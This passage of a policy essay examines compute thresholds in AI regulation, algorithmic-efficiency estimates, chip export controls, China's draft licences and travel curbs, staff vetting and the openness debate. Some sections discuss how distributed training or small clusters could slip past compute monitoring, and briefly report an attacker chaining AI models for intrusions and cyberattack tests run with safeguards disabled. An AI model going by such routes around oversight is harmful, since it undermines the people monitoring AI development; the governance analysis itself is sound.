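| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 24% |
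| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| K2-Horizon, 32B dense model | 32.2 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |

Marin's own figure is slightly higher, at 2.7 × 10²⁴. All six runs fall below the EU threshold, and Kimi K2 reached only 3% of the American state threshold. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) probably falls below the EU threshold too. The paper reports pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens, so the model would need more than 130 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁵. About 70% of the model's training text came from collections Nvidia had already released, which suggests newcomers can now get much of their data, as well as their settings, from public sources.

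The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) is not enough to determine whether the model crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because it gives 104 billion active parameters but no token count. At that size, pretraining passes 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. If it used 25 trillion, pretraining took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K3 also went through extensive reinforcement learning, so its total may well exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

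According to a recital of the Act, the EU total includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pretraining. This matters for models such as the largest one in *K2-Horizon*, whose developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because it requires only a forward pass. If a model with 30 billion active parameters generated all the synthetic text, that would add about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of the pretraining total. A model with 100 billion active parameters would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 4.4 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold.

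If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the Act's definition suggests, it correctly excludes these six models, because none of them was the best in the world at its release. Lawmakers never intended it to cover every competent large model.

The threshold works less well as a measure of a fixed level of ability. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better with less than a tenth of that compute. The K2-Horizon family gives a more controlled example of the same problem, because its team trained a 32-billion-parameter dense model and a sparse model with 4.7 billion active parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 4.3 × 10²⁴.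 A threshold between those two figures would cover the dense model but not the sparse one, even though they perform similarly.

Developers can also gain capability without adding to the pretraining total. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to approach frontier capability while staying under a threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model
- reusing parts of existing models
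- expanding a model that somebody has already trained
- spending more compute when the model answers

None of the rules the study lists imposes any duty for the compute used to run a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe that phase and because nobody would have to remeasure a model after each round of fine-tuning. That was more reasonable when later phases added less. Almost all of Trinity's 72-point gain on a mathematics test came after pretraining.

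Stable training does not change a model's compute total, as long as regulators count only the successful attempt. A stable recipe lets more developers finish a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but it does not move any particular model across it.

### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Algorithmic progress does move models across a threshold. Suppose a certain level of capability takes C₀ operations today, and the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes

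C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

Researchers disagree widely about g. The lowest commonly cited rate is a factor of 3 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes that rate to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. MIRI favours international restraint on AI development.

A middle estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that

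capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much a developer gains from more compute with the same recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation share the same data and methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

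MIRI's researcher was asking a different question when he estimated 60. From models released between 2023 and 2025, he selected those that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. He fitted a line through these models at each capability level and averaged the slopes with weights he chose himself. The median slope gives a factor of 16 instead. For the following year, he forecast a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

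Starting from a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the rates give very different results:

| Yearly factor g | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would in two years take about as much compute as training Kimi K2 did. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the same capability would take less than a tenth of GPT-3's training compute.

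The highest rate is hard to believe as a forecast over two years. Records for the least compute can come from distilled models, and the count leaves out the compute used to train the models they learned from. Developers may also tune later models more closely to the benchmarks. The rate seems to be a better measure of how quickly followers can reproduce a known ability than of how quickly pretraining improves. *Kimi K3* reports a much lower figure for pretraining, about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released a year earlier. That is close to the lowest estimate, though one company's gain cannot establish the rate for the whole field.

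The one-off saving from stability, a factor of about 1.4 in the earlier example, is small next to any of these rates. It equals nearly four months of progress at a factor of 3 a year, just over two months at 6 and one month at 60. Published recipes would matter far more for thresholds if they also spread the efficiency gains, as Moonshot's reports on Muon and the design of K3 partly do.

Leaders' growing budgets create the opposite problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator who wants to cover only the leaders would have to raise the threshold about fourfold every year, while one who wants to cover a fixed dangerous ability would have to lower it by a factor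 of g, so a single threshold cannot do both. The proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would serve the first aim but leave more of second-tier developers' capable models below the threshold. The law firm Cravath (2026) doubts that definitions based on FLOP will last as training becomes more efficient.

### Why the largest investors still get there first

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the developer with the largest budget still reaches a new capability first when compute requirements fall, and the others follow.

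If budgets stay fixed and everyone has the same methods, the last column of the table also shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute waits to match a capability the leader has reached, which is between 7 and 25 months. The leader's later spending lets it reach the next capability sooner but does not lengthen this wait, because the capability being matched has not changed. A follower can shorten the wait by buying more chips, using a better recipe or, most drastically, downloading the leader's model if the leader releases its parameters.

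Pilz and colleagues conclude that closer oversight of the largest investors addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time. They want governments to require those companies to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results, so that others can prepare before the capabilities spread. A leading model might find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence, they think governments might have to act against the spread of a capability itself.

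Kimi K3's results in cyberattack tests fit this account. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and cyber security, K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same performance.

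The gap is real, but one success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try again. K3 is also open-weight, so anyone can run it without a provider's safeguards. The leaders could therefore keep a clear advantage while a dangerous ability becomes widely available, and a law aimed only at the leaders would not address that wider availability.

### A closing window or a lasting lead

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, describes a possible international agreement under which states would ban training above a compute threshold, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and let each other verify the results. People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

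The threshold in such an agreement works only if dangerous models require clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor and models trained below the threshold remain harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions, so states would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks the scheme would probably become unworkable at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. He considers this progress almost impossible to reverse, unlike weaknesses in monitoring hardware, which states could repair. Distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, could also let developers use clusters too small for inspectors to monitor.

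Developers on the scale of Arcee and Marin are already hard to monitor. Executive Order 14110 required cloud companies to report clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Marin's 768 chips have a combined peak speed of roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8-bit precision, about 4% of that threshold. If models trained on such clusters stopped being harmless, monitoring would have to cover much smaller clusters than the order did.

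A dangerous model is also harder to contain than to prevent. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that no one can prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. He recommends acting early, because nobody can say in advance when it will be too late. Governments could require chips that report their location, steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places.

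Barnett expects an agreement to be harder to reach as AI development spreads to more countries, because more governments would have to take part. He does not single out recipes for stable training, but a recipe that let another ten states train competent models would add to that difficulty, even if it did not change the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

The opposing view is that compute still largely determines who leads. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to it. The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the argument, and The Decoder reports the claim that a small, skilled lab can greatly reduce the compute needed for a frontier model. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agrees that talent made up for much of Moonshot's compute shortage. But he adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, which would mean that K3 depended on compute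 more than the export rules suggest.

Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical in *On Kimi K3*. He cites a preliminary, unofficial capability score that put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and he thinks a model of 2.8 trillion parameters might be expected to perform about that well. On this reading, Moonshot improved largely by building a bigger model. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts expect demand for compute to keep rising. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, described efficiency as a response to scarcity: "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026).

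The two views conflict less than they seem to. Barnett is concerned with the least compute that a dangerous model requires, which can fall even while the company with the most chips stays ahead. The evidence that compute determines the leader supports chip controls as a way to hold back a rival. It is less reassuring about a fixed level of danger, for which the value of g matters most. Thresholds and monitored clusters could still work for several years if g is near 3, but only for months if it stays near 60.

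### What chip controls still limit

DeepSeek's figures give a way to estimate how many chips these runs need. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours, so each chip sustained about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The H200 has the same peak speed and more memory, so it is reasonable to assume a similar rate.

| Size of run | 1,000 H200 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
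|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Kimi K2) | 100 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 340 days | 34 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 9 years | 340 days | 34 days |

Real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, so the largest ones would take longer. But a thousand chips are enough for a run like Kimi K2's, and a country could obtain that many through a small licence, a rental contract abroad or smuggling. Export controls can hardly prevent a single run of this size, but they can make a run of 10²⁶ FLOP difficult, because it needs tens of thousands of chips for months.

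A company also needs chips for much more than its final run. At the ratios Denain and Wu found, research as a whole takes four to ten times as much compute as the final runs, so a developer of a model like Kimi K2 would need roughly 4,000 to 10,000 H200s for a hundred days, and more to serve customers. Even under the argument The Decoder reports, a small lab might be able to train a frontier model without being able to afford to serve it.

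A better recipe makes each of these chips more productive. Suppose a developer has 1,000 H200s for 100 days, enough for one run like Kimi K2's. If half of its attempts fail, those chips yield about 0.67 finished models on average. If one attempt in ten fails, they yield 0.95. The same shipment, illicit or licensed, now yields about 40% more finished models, so small leaks matter more, but blocking a shipment also sets the buyer back further. Stable recipes therefore make export controls less effective at keeping new developers out, but more effective at limiting how much an experienced rival can do.

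Chip controls do less to slow the invention of new methods. In his earlier study of pretraining innovations, Barnett found that a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much in rival states. But the compute used to develop such innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation with substantial experiments would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028, and controls could then begin to affect research too.

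### Recipes on restricted and Chinese chips

The recipes have already worked on chips designed to comply with export controls. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia built the H800 for the Chinese market by slowing the connections between chips. The American government banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on H800s. Their developers had to use the slower connections efficiently, and they published much of what they learned.

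Huawei's Ascend processors are a harder test, because they use different software and handle some number formats differently. In April 2025 Huawei reported that it had pretrained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule, that took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the EU threshold and more than three times as much as Kimi K2 took. So at least one run of this scale has apparently finished without American chips.

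Huawei's researchers normalised the output of each layer, with a smaller initial scale in deeper models, and reported that this effectively eliminated loss spikes. Arcee used much the same method to train Trinity Large on Nvidia's chips. Methods like this and QK-Clip can be used on different types of chip because they change what the model computes, not how the hardware does it.

Other parts of a recipe transfer less easily to different chips. Low-precision arithmetic caused StepFun's irrecoverable spikes, and a different chip can round numbers differently. The software that spreads experts across a cluster has to match the chips and their connections. Huawei's team had to do much of this work itself for a later mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, and reported reaching 30% of the peak speed of about 6,000 Ascend chips. That is within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and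 Wu assumed for pretraining in general. Huawei's engineers know its chips best, so an outside developer would probably do worse.

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had not completed a successful run, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model. Few developers had more experience with stable pretraining at the time, so DeepSeek's difficulty probably lay in the hardware and its software.

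Huawei's claims also need more outside checking. In July 2025 an anonymous group alleged that a smaller Pangu model was derived from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which Huawei denied. The allegation did not concern Pangu Ultra, but it shows why a company's account of a run on its own chips is weaker evidence than a run by an independent team. Such a team would need a stable method, enough chips and software mature enough to keep them in use, and the published recipes mainly supply the method.

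## Whether training know-how can itself be restricted

Chip controls do not restrict training recipes. Governments and laboratories could also try to restrict this know-how by limiting what developers publish, where researchers travel or what research anyone may do, and by making company files harder to steal. In 2026 China began to restrict the travel of private-sector AI researchers and proposed export licences for some training methods. Others have proposed tighter publication norms, staff vetting and limits on research.

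### Publishing less, or later

In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier argued that developers should publish less and wait longer before publishing. He estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays slowed other developers significantly but did not estimate by how much. He guessed that if nobody had published the papers on GPT-3 and its scaling laws, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

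Cottier also wanted leading developers to privately discuss the risks of disclosure. He estimated a 20% chance (interval 1% to 50%) that well-prepared talks would lead them to publish one fewer major insight a year. By "major" he meant something like DeepMind's 2022 scaling laws. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, the threefold reduction from those laws equals about seven months of progress, so withholding even one such insight could matter.

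He advised developers to stop releasing large new datasets and instead offer "structured access," which lets others train on a dataset without receiving a copy. Nvidia has since released large datasets publicly, and these supplied most of the text for Motif 3.

Cottier aimed these proposals at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, which he was 70% confident would become more secretive anyway. The stable-training recipes came mostly from smaller companies, which have good reasons to publish. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up some revenue by releasing their weights and designs, but won trust, users and name recognition around the world. An agreement among the three leaders would not change those incentives.

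Secrecy by one company would also have achieved little in this case. DeepSeek, Huawei and Moonshot each reported a smooth training run of more than 13 trillion tokens within about eight months, and Huawei and Moonshot used different methods.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, offers a more general test, which is whether a publication helps people who would misuse a technology more than people who would protect against misuse. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, and on whether defenders can turn it into adequate protection. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more because the maker can fix it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers could not assume the same about their own work.

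By this test, a method such as QK-Clip does little to help attackers or defenders. It reveals no flaw for defenders to fix, and an attacker could use it only with enough chips for a very large run. Other developers were also solving the same problem independently. The main reason to publish it is therefore its value to science and to smaller developers. Publishing a recipe that cut compute tenfold, as Magic claims its own does, would be harder to justify because it would let people with far fewer chips train strong models.

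### China's draft licences for training methods

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* in The Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets.

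ChinaTalk reports that the new licences would cover the weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture of the largest or best models, along with the technology for optimising their training. A model falls under the rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations

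The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), advises companies to check whether they are supplying any of these technologies separately, not just whether they are handing over a complete model. A consultant who took only a training method abroad might therefore need a licence.

Few existing models meet the size conditions. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above 10²⁶ FLOP as of 20 October and only four with 2 trillion parameters or more, including Kimi K3. Kimi K2 is well below both thresholds, so it could qualify only through the top-ten condition. That condition is loose because the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by usage, safety or training efficiency as well as overall performance. A fairly small model could qualify because its developers had found an unusually efficient way to train it, and that kind of recipe would be the most useful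 to newcomers.

The rule would not reach the recipes already in print. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a Xinhua interview published on the day of the announcement, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the controls would exclude technology that had entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. A rule that covered them would be unenforceable, because anyone can keep a copy of QK-Clip's 18 lines and no government can find and delete every copy.

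Companies that want to open-source a covered technology in future would get an automatic licence, normally as soon as they applied, according to the spokesperson. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to release new models quickly, before the rule becomes final. If they do, the proposal will speed up publication at first.

The draft mainly protects what the public recipes leave out. Chinese developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and code private, and these would remain controlled. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and require licences for many of those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that these restrictions could apply even if the data never leave the country.

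In early December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the rules as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Since 16 October, however, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Another law firm, Akin, says in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it is still unsettled which activities they must register. The form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

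### Restricting travel

China's other new control applies to people. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Some of them previously had to report their plans but not necessarily wait for permission, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the version of the report carried by The Straits Times. China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. The new control differs in that officials choose people partly by their individual importance to the country, not only by rank or employer.

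Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports that the restrictions were extended in September to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. A separate regulation came into force on 15 September. According to the Taiwanese news report *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), it allows officials to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

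These measures suggest that officials think much of the valuable knowledge is still in engineers' heads, since there would be little reason to restrict their travel if papers and code contained everything. Some of that knowledge may be tacit, but an engineer may also know secrets that would fit on one page, such as the proportions of a data mixture or the result of a failed run, and could tell them to a foreign company. Requiring travel approval makes sense for protecting either kind of knowledge, so it is limited evidence that the knowledge is tacit.

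The restrictions cover travel, but engineers can also pass on knowledge by email or video call. The restrictions may also drive people away. Bloomberg warned that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes founders who continue to move to Singapore, some with little more than an idea. Several recent arrivals cited the reported restrictions on relatives as a reason not to return. These are a handful of interviews, and most of the founders want access to American investors, so it is hard to say how many left because of the rules.

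Hiring a veteran is probably the quickest way for a newcomer to learn what a recipe omits. China's travel approvals make it harder to hire from Chinese laboratories, but Arcee and Marin got their outside help in the United States. A government laboratory in another country could also recruit from American or European companies, so one country's travel rules would do more to make experience harder to get than to cut off the supply.

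### Vetting foreign staff in the United States

American laboratories depend heavily on foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. This reliance became a legal problem for Anthropic in June 2026.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. It also shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June.

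The department's order drew on the long-standing principle of deemed exports. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Officials had also considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

Just Security opposes a general ban and recommends stricter checks for employees with more access. Most foreign staff would need only basic screening. People who query unreleased models or test whether those models can help with weapons would face a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Aerospace and chip companies have long used similar access plans. Some Chinese employees would still need individual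 licences because the exemptions for nationals of partner countries do not cover China.

Vetting of this kind focuses mainly on which files and models an employee can access. An engineer who knows how to rescue an unstable run, but who cannot access the weights or any unreleased model, might get only the lightest check. That engineer could then resign and take most of that skill to a foreign laboratory. China's travel rules take more account of this risk, but copying them would do more harm to the United States because so many of its researchers come from abroad, and many of them could go elsewhere.

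### Theft

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), April testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists algorithms and the tacit knowledge needed for training among the things China may want to steal, along with model weights and chips. Lohn, who studies AI and cyber security at Georgetown University, thinks China's motives are mixed. He sees American companies as racing to build the most capable systems, while Chinese companies try to reach as many users as possible with cheaper models that are good enough. A country that puts wide use first has less need for its rivals' best methods.

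Until recently, a thief who wanted tacit knowledge had to recruit or coerce the people who held it, and Lohn says China has done both. He expects such theft to get easier because companies are now writing down how they operate so that AI agents can help. His example is the lithography machine, which is hard to build even from stolen designs and harder to keep running, because running it takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. When a company puts such experience into files, a hacker can copy more of it.

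A training laboratory that did the same would have records of every odd loss curve and of why someone decided to intervene. Published recipes mostly omit these judgements. Meta's OPT-175B logbook is a small public example of such records. Lohn gives no case of anyone stealing records like these, so the theft is a forecast.

He recommends mandatory security standards for AI developers, better sharing of threat information between companies and government, and policies that attract and keep foreign researchers. He suggests applying the standards only to developers above a compute or revenue threshold, as California's law does, to spare small companies the cost. But a small company can hold a valuable recipe. Magic may have one, and the run it described used far too little compute for the standards to apply.

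### Restricting the research itself

Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, goes furthest. His proposed international agreement would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or that helps developers split a training run across many sites. He thinks a halt could not last more than a few months without some restriction of this kind, because algorithmic progress would let developers train increasingly capable models below the agreement's compute threshold.

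Checking that other countries comply is difficult. Barnett suggests that inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but this fails if researchers move to a state that refuses to cooperate. States would also have to show that they had no secret programmes, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may keep them out of classified research too. This can cause an agreement to fail even if nobody is cheating, because each side still has to convince the other that it is complying.

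Two things make the problem more manageable. Barnett argues that few people can currently push the frontier forward, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret project without anyone noticing. He also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. Inspectors enforcing limits on training know-how would have a harder task than counting missiles, however, because they would have to judge whether a conversation about optimisers described forbidden work.

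That line would be hard to draw for stable-training methods. QK-Clip hardly changed the loss in Moonshot's small trials, so in a narrow sense it added no capability, but it may have helped a far larger run finish. Marin's engineers added QK-norm mid-training as a repair, which looks more like maintenance than research. Barnett does not try to settle the exact scope of the ban.

Many of these experiments would also be hard to detect. Eight H100 chips were enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study, so inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on what researchers told them.

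### The case for openness

All these restrictions have drawbacks, and developers who work in the open make a serious case against them. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, argues that science advances when people everywhere can observe, test and dispute results. It says that if researchers cannot inspect and alter AI systems, both the study of AI and the use of AI in science will fall behind private research. Its chairman, David Siegel, said that the frontier "shouldn't be built inside a black box".

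Marin releases its code, data recipe and checkpoints as well as its finished models, which lets researchers in other fields reuse the tools. Open Athena says that MarinDNA, a 1-billion-parameter genetics model built on the same platform, competes with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 despite using about 1,980 times less training compute. The developers made this comparison themselves, but outsiders can check it.

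Open development also helps regulators, who cannot independently verify the training compute that companies report. When a developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, anyone can quickly estimate the compute used. A rule that discouraged publication would therefore make compute thresholds harder to enforce.

Smaller countries also have reason to value openness because it makes them less dependent on foreign companies. The Swiss universities that built Apertus presented it as a blueprint for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build and control itself. Their concern gained support in June 2026, when customers around the world lost access to two leading models for more than two weeks after one letter from a US government department. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model from a country that already ran it on its own computers. A published recipe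 also helps the country train a replacement if foreign companies stop releasing weights.

China's draft makes that possibility more real. The commerce ministry spokesperson promised easier technology transfers to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but Beijing could withdraw that help. Lohn considers the American side and sees a loss for the United States, because free Chinese models reduce the influence it would otherwise have as the world's supplier.

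Open recipes do not make a country fully independent, because it still needs chips. Jensen Huang's foundation donated the chips for Marin, and Huang praised the project for giving researchers everywhere access to frontier-scale models. His company, Nvidia, also gains when more organisations train such models.

The main objection to publishing training methods is that anyone can use them, including people whom governments have good reason to slow down. Open Athena's launch announcement does not address this. The objection is weak for stability methods, because leading laboratories probably already had them and they do not reduce the compute a perfect run needs. It is much stronger for the weights of a dangerous model, which people could run on a few chips without any training skill.

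### AI agents that supply the skill

Controls on people and papers would not cover another possible source of training skill, an AI agent that could write and debug training code. Barnett argues that such an agent would make limits on human researchers far less effective. He therefore counts a model that can greatly speed up AI research as catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no direct harm. People could run such a model on a few chips to find better training methods.

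As a rough estimate from Cottier's cost model, an agent that supplied all of a top laboratory's skill would cut a newcomer's compute bill by a factor of about four. One that only raised the newcomer to the level of the experienced start-up in his model would cut it by a factor of 1.7. Either way, the newcomer would still have to pay for the final run.

The effect on the number of newcomers could be larger. Cottier guessed that, for GPT-3-like models, lack of expertise stops four out of five organisations that could otherwise enter. If that proportion holds, an agent that fully substituted for that expertise might increase the number of entrants up to fivefold.

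Some of the best evidence that agents can do work of this kind comes from cyber security. Lohn reports that an AI system from the company XBow topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws in 2025, ahead of every human. By April 2026, Anthropic had a backlog of thousands of flaws that its Mythos model had found. Lohn also describes an attacker in China who combined about twenty AI models to break into real organisations. The attacker used ordinary techniques but gained an advantage from the system's ability to try many approaches.

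Much of the work of preparing a training run can also be tested quickly. An engineer speeding up the software that spreads a model's experts across chips can measure the effect of a change and try again within minutes. Agents should be good at this kind of work, which was a large part of what Marin's team did in the weeks before its launch.

An agent gets far fewer attempts at a full-size training run than at finding software flaws, and faults such as Trinity's collapsing experts can take a long time to appear. Success at finding software flaws is therefore weak evidence that an agent could tell whether a run in its third week is in trouble. A better test would give an inexperienced team a good agent, the published recipes and enough chips, and compare the team's failed starts with Arcee's.

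Open development may make agents more useful for this purpose. Marin offers a command-line tool and a set of "skills" (usually instruction files for AI agents) for querying its record of experiments. An agent could search the whole record whenever a run behaved strangely, whereas a new engineer would need months to read it. Published failures, which few companies disclose, would then be more useful to an agent than to a human reader.

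Controls on knowledge do little to stop people from getting help with training code from AI models. Many capable coding models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, have public weights. The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson said that letting foreign customers use a restricted model over the internet would not count as exporting it, although the draft lists some advanced agents separately. An engineer at DeepSeek may therefore need permission to visit Singapore, while a company in Singapore could ask a Chinese model for help with its training code without anyone's approval. The American order of June 2026 prevented this kind of help from two models, but only by cutting off every user.

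AI agents may still help the leading laboratories more than newcomers. Just Security notes that the models companies use internally are typically more capable than those they release. A newcomer with a public model could get enough help to finish its first large training run, while the leaders used better models and far more chips to improve their next run.
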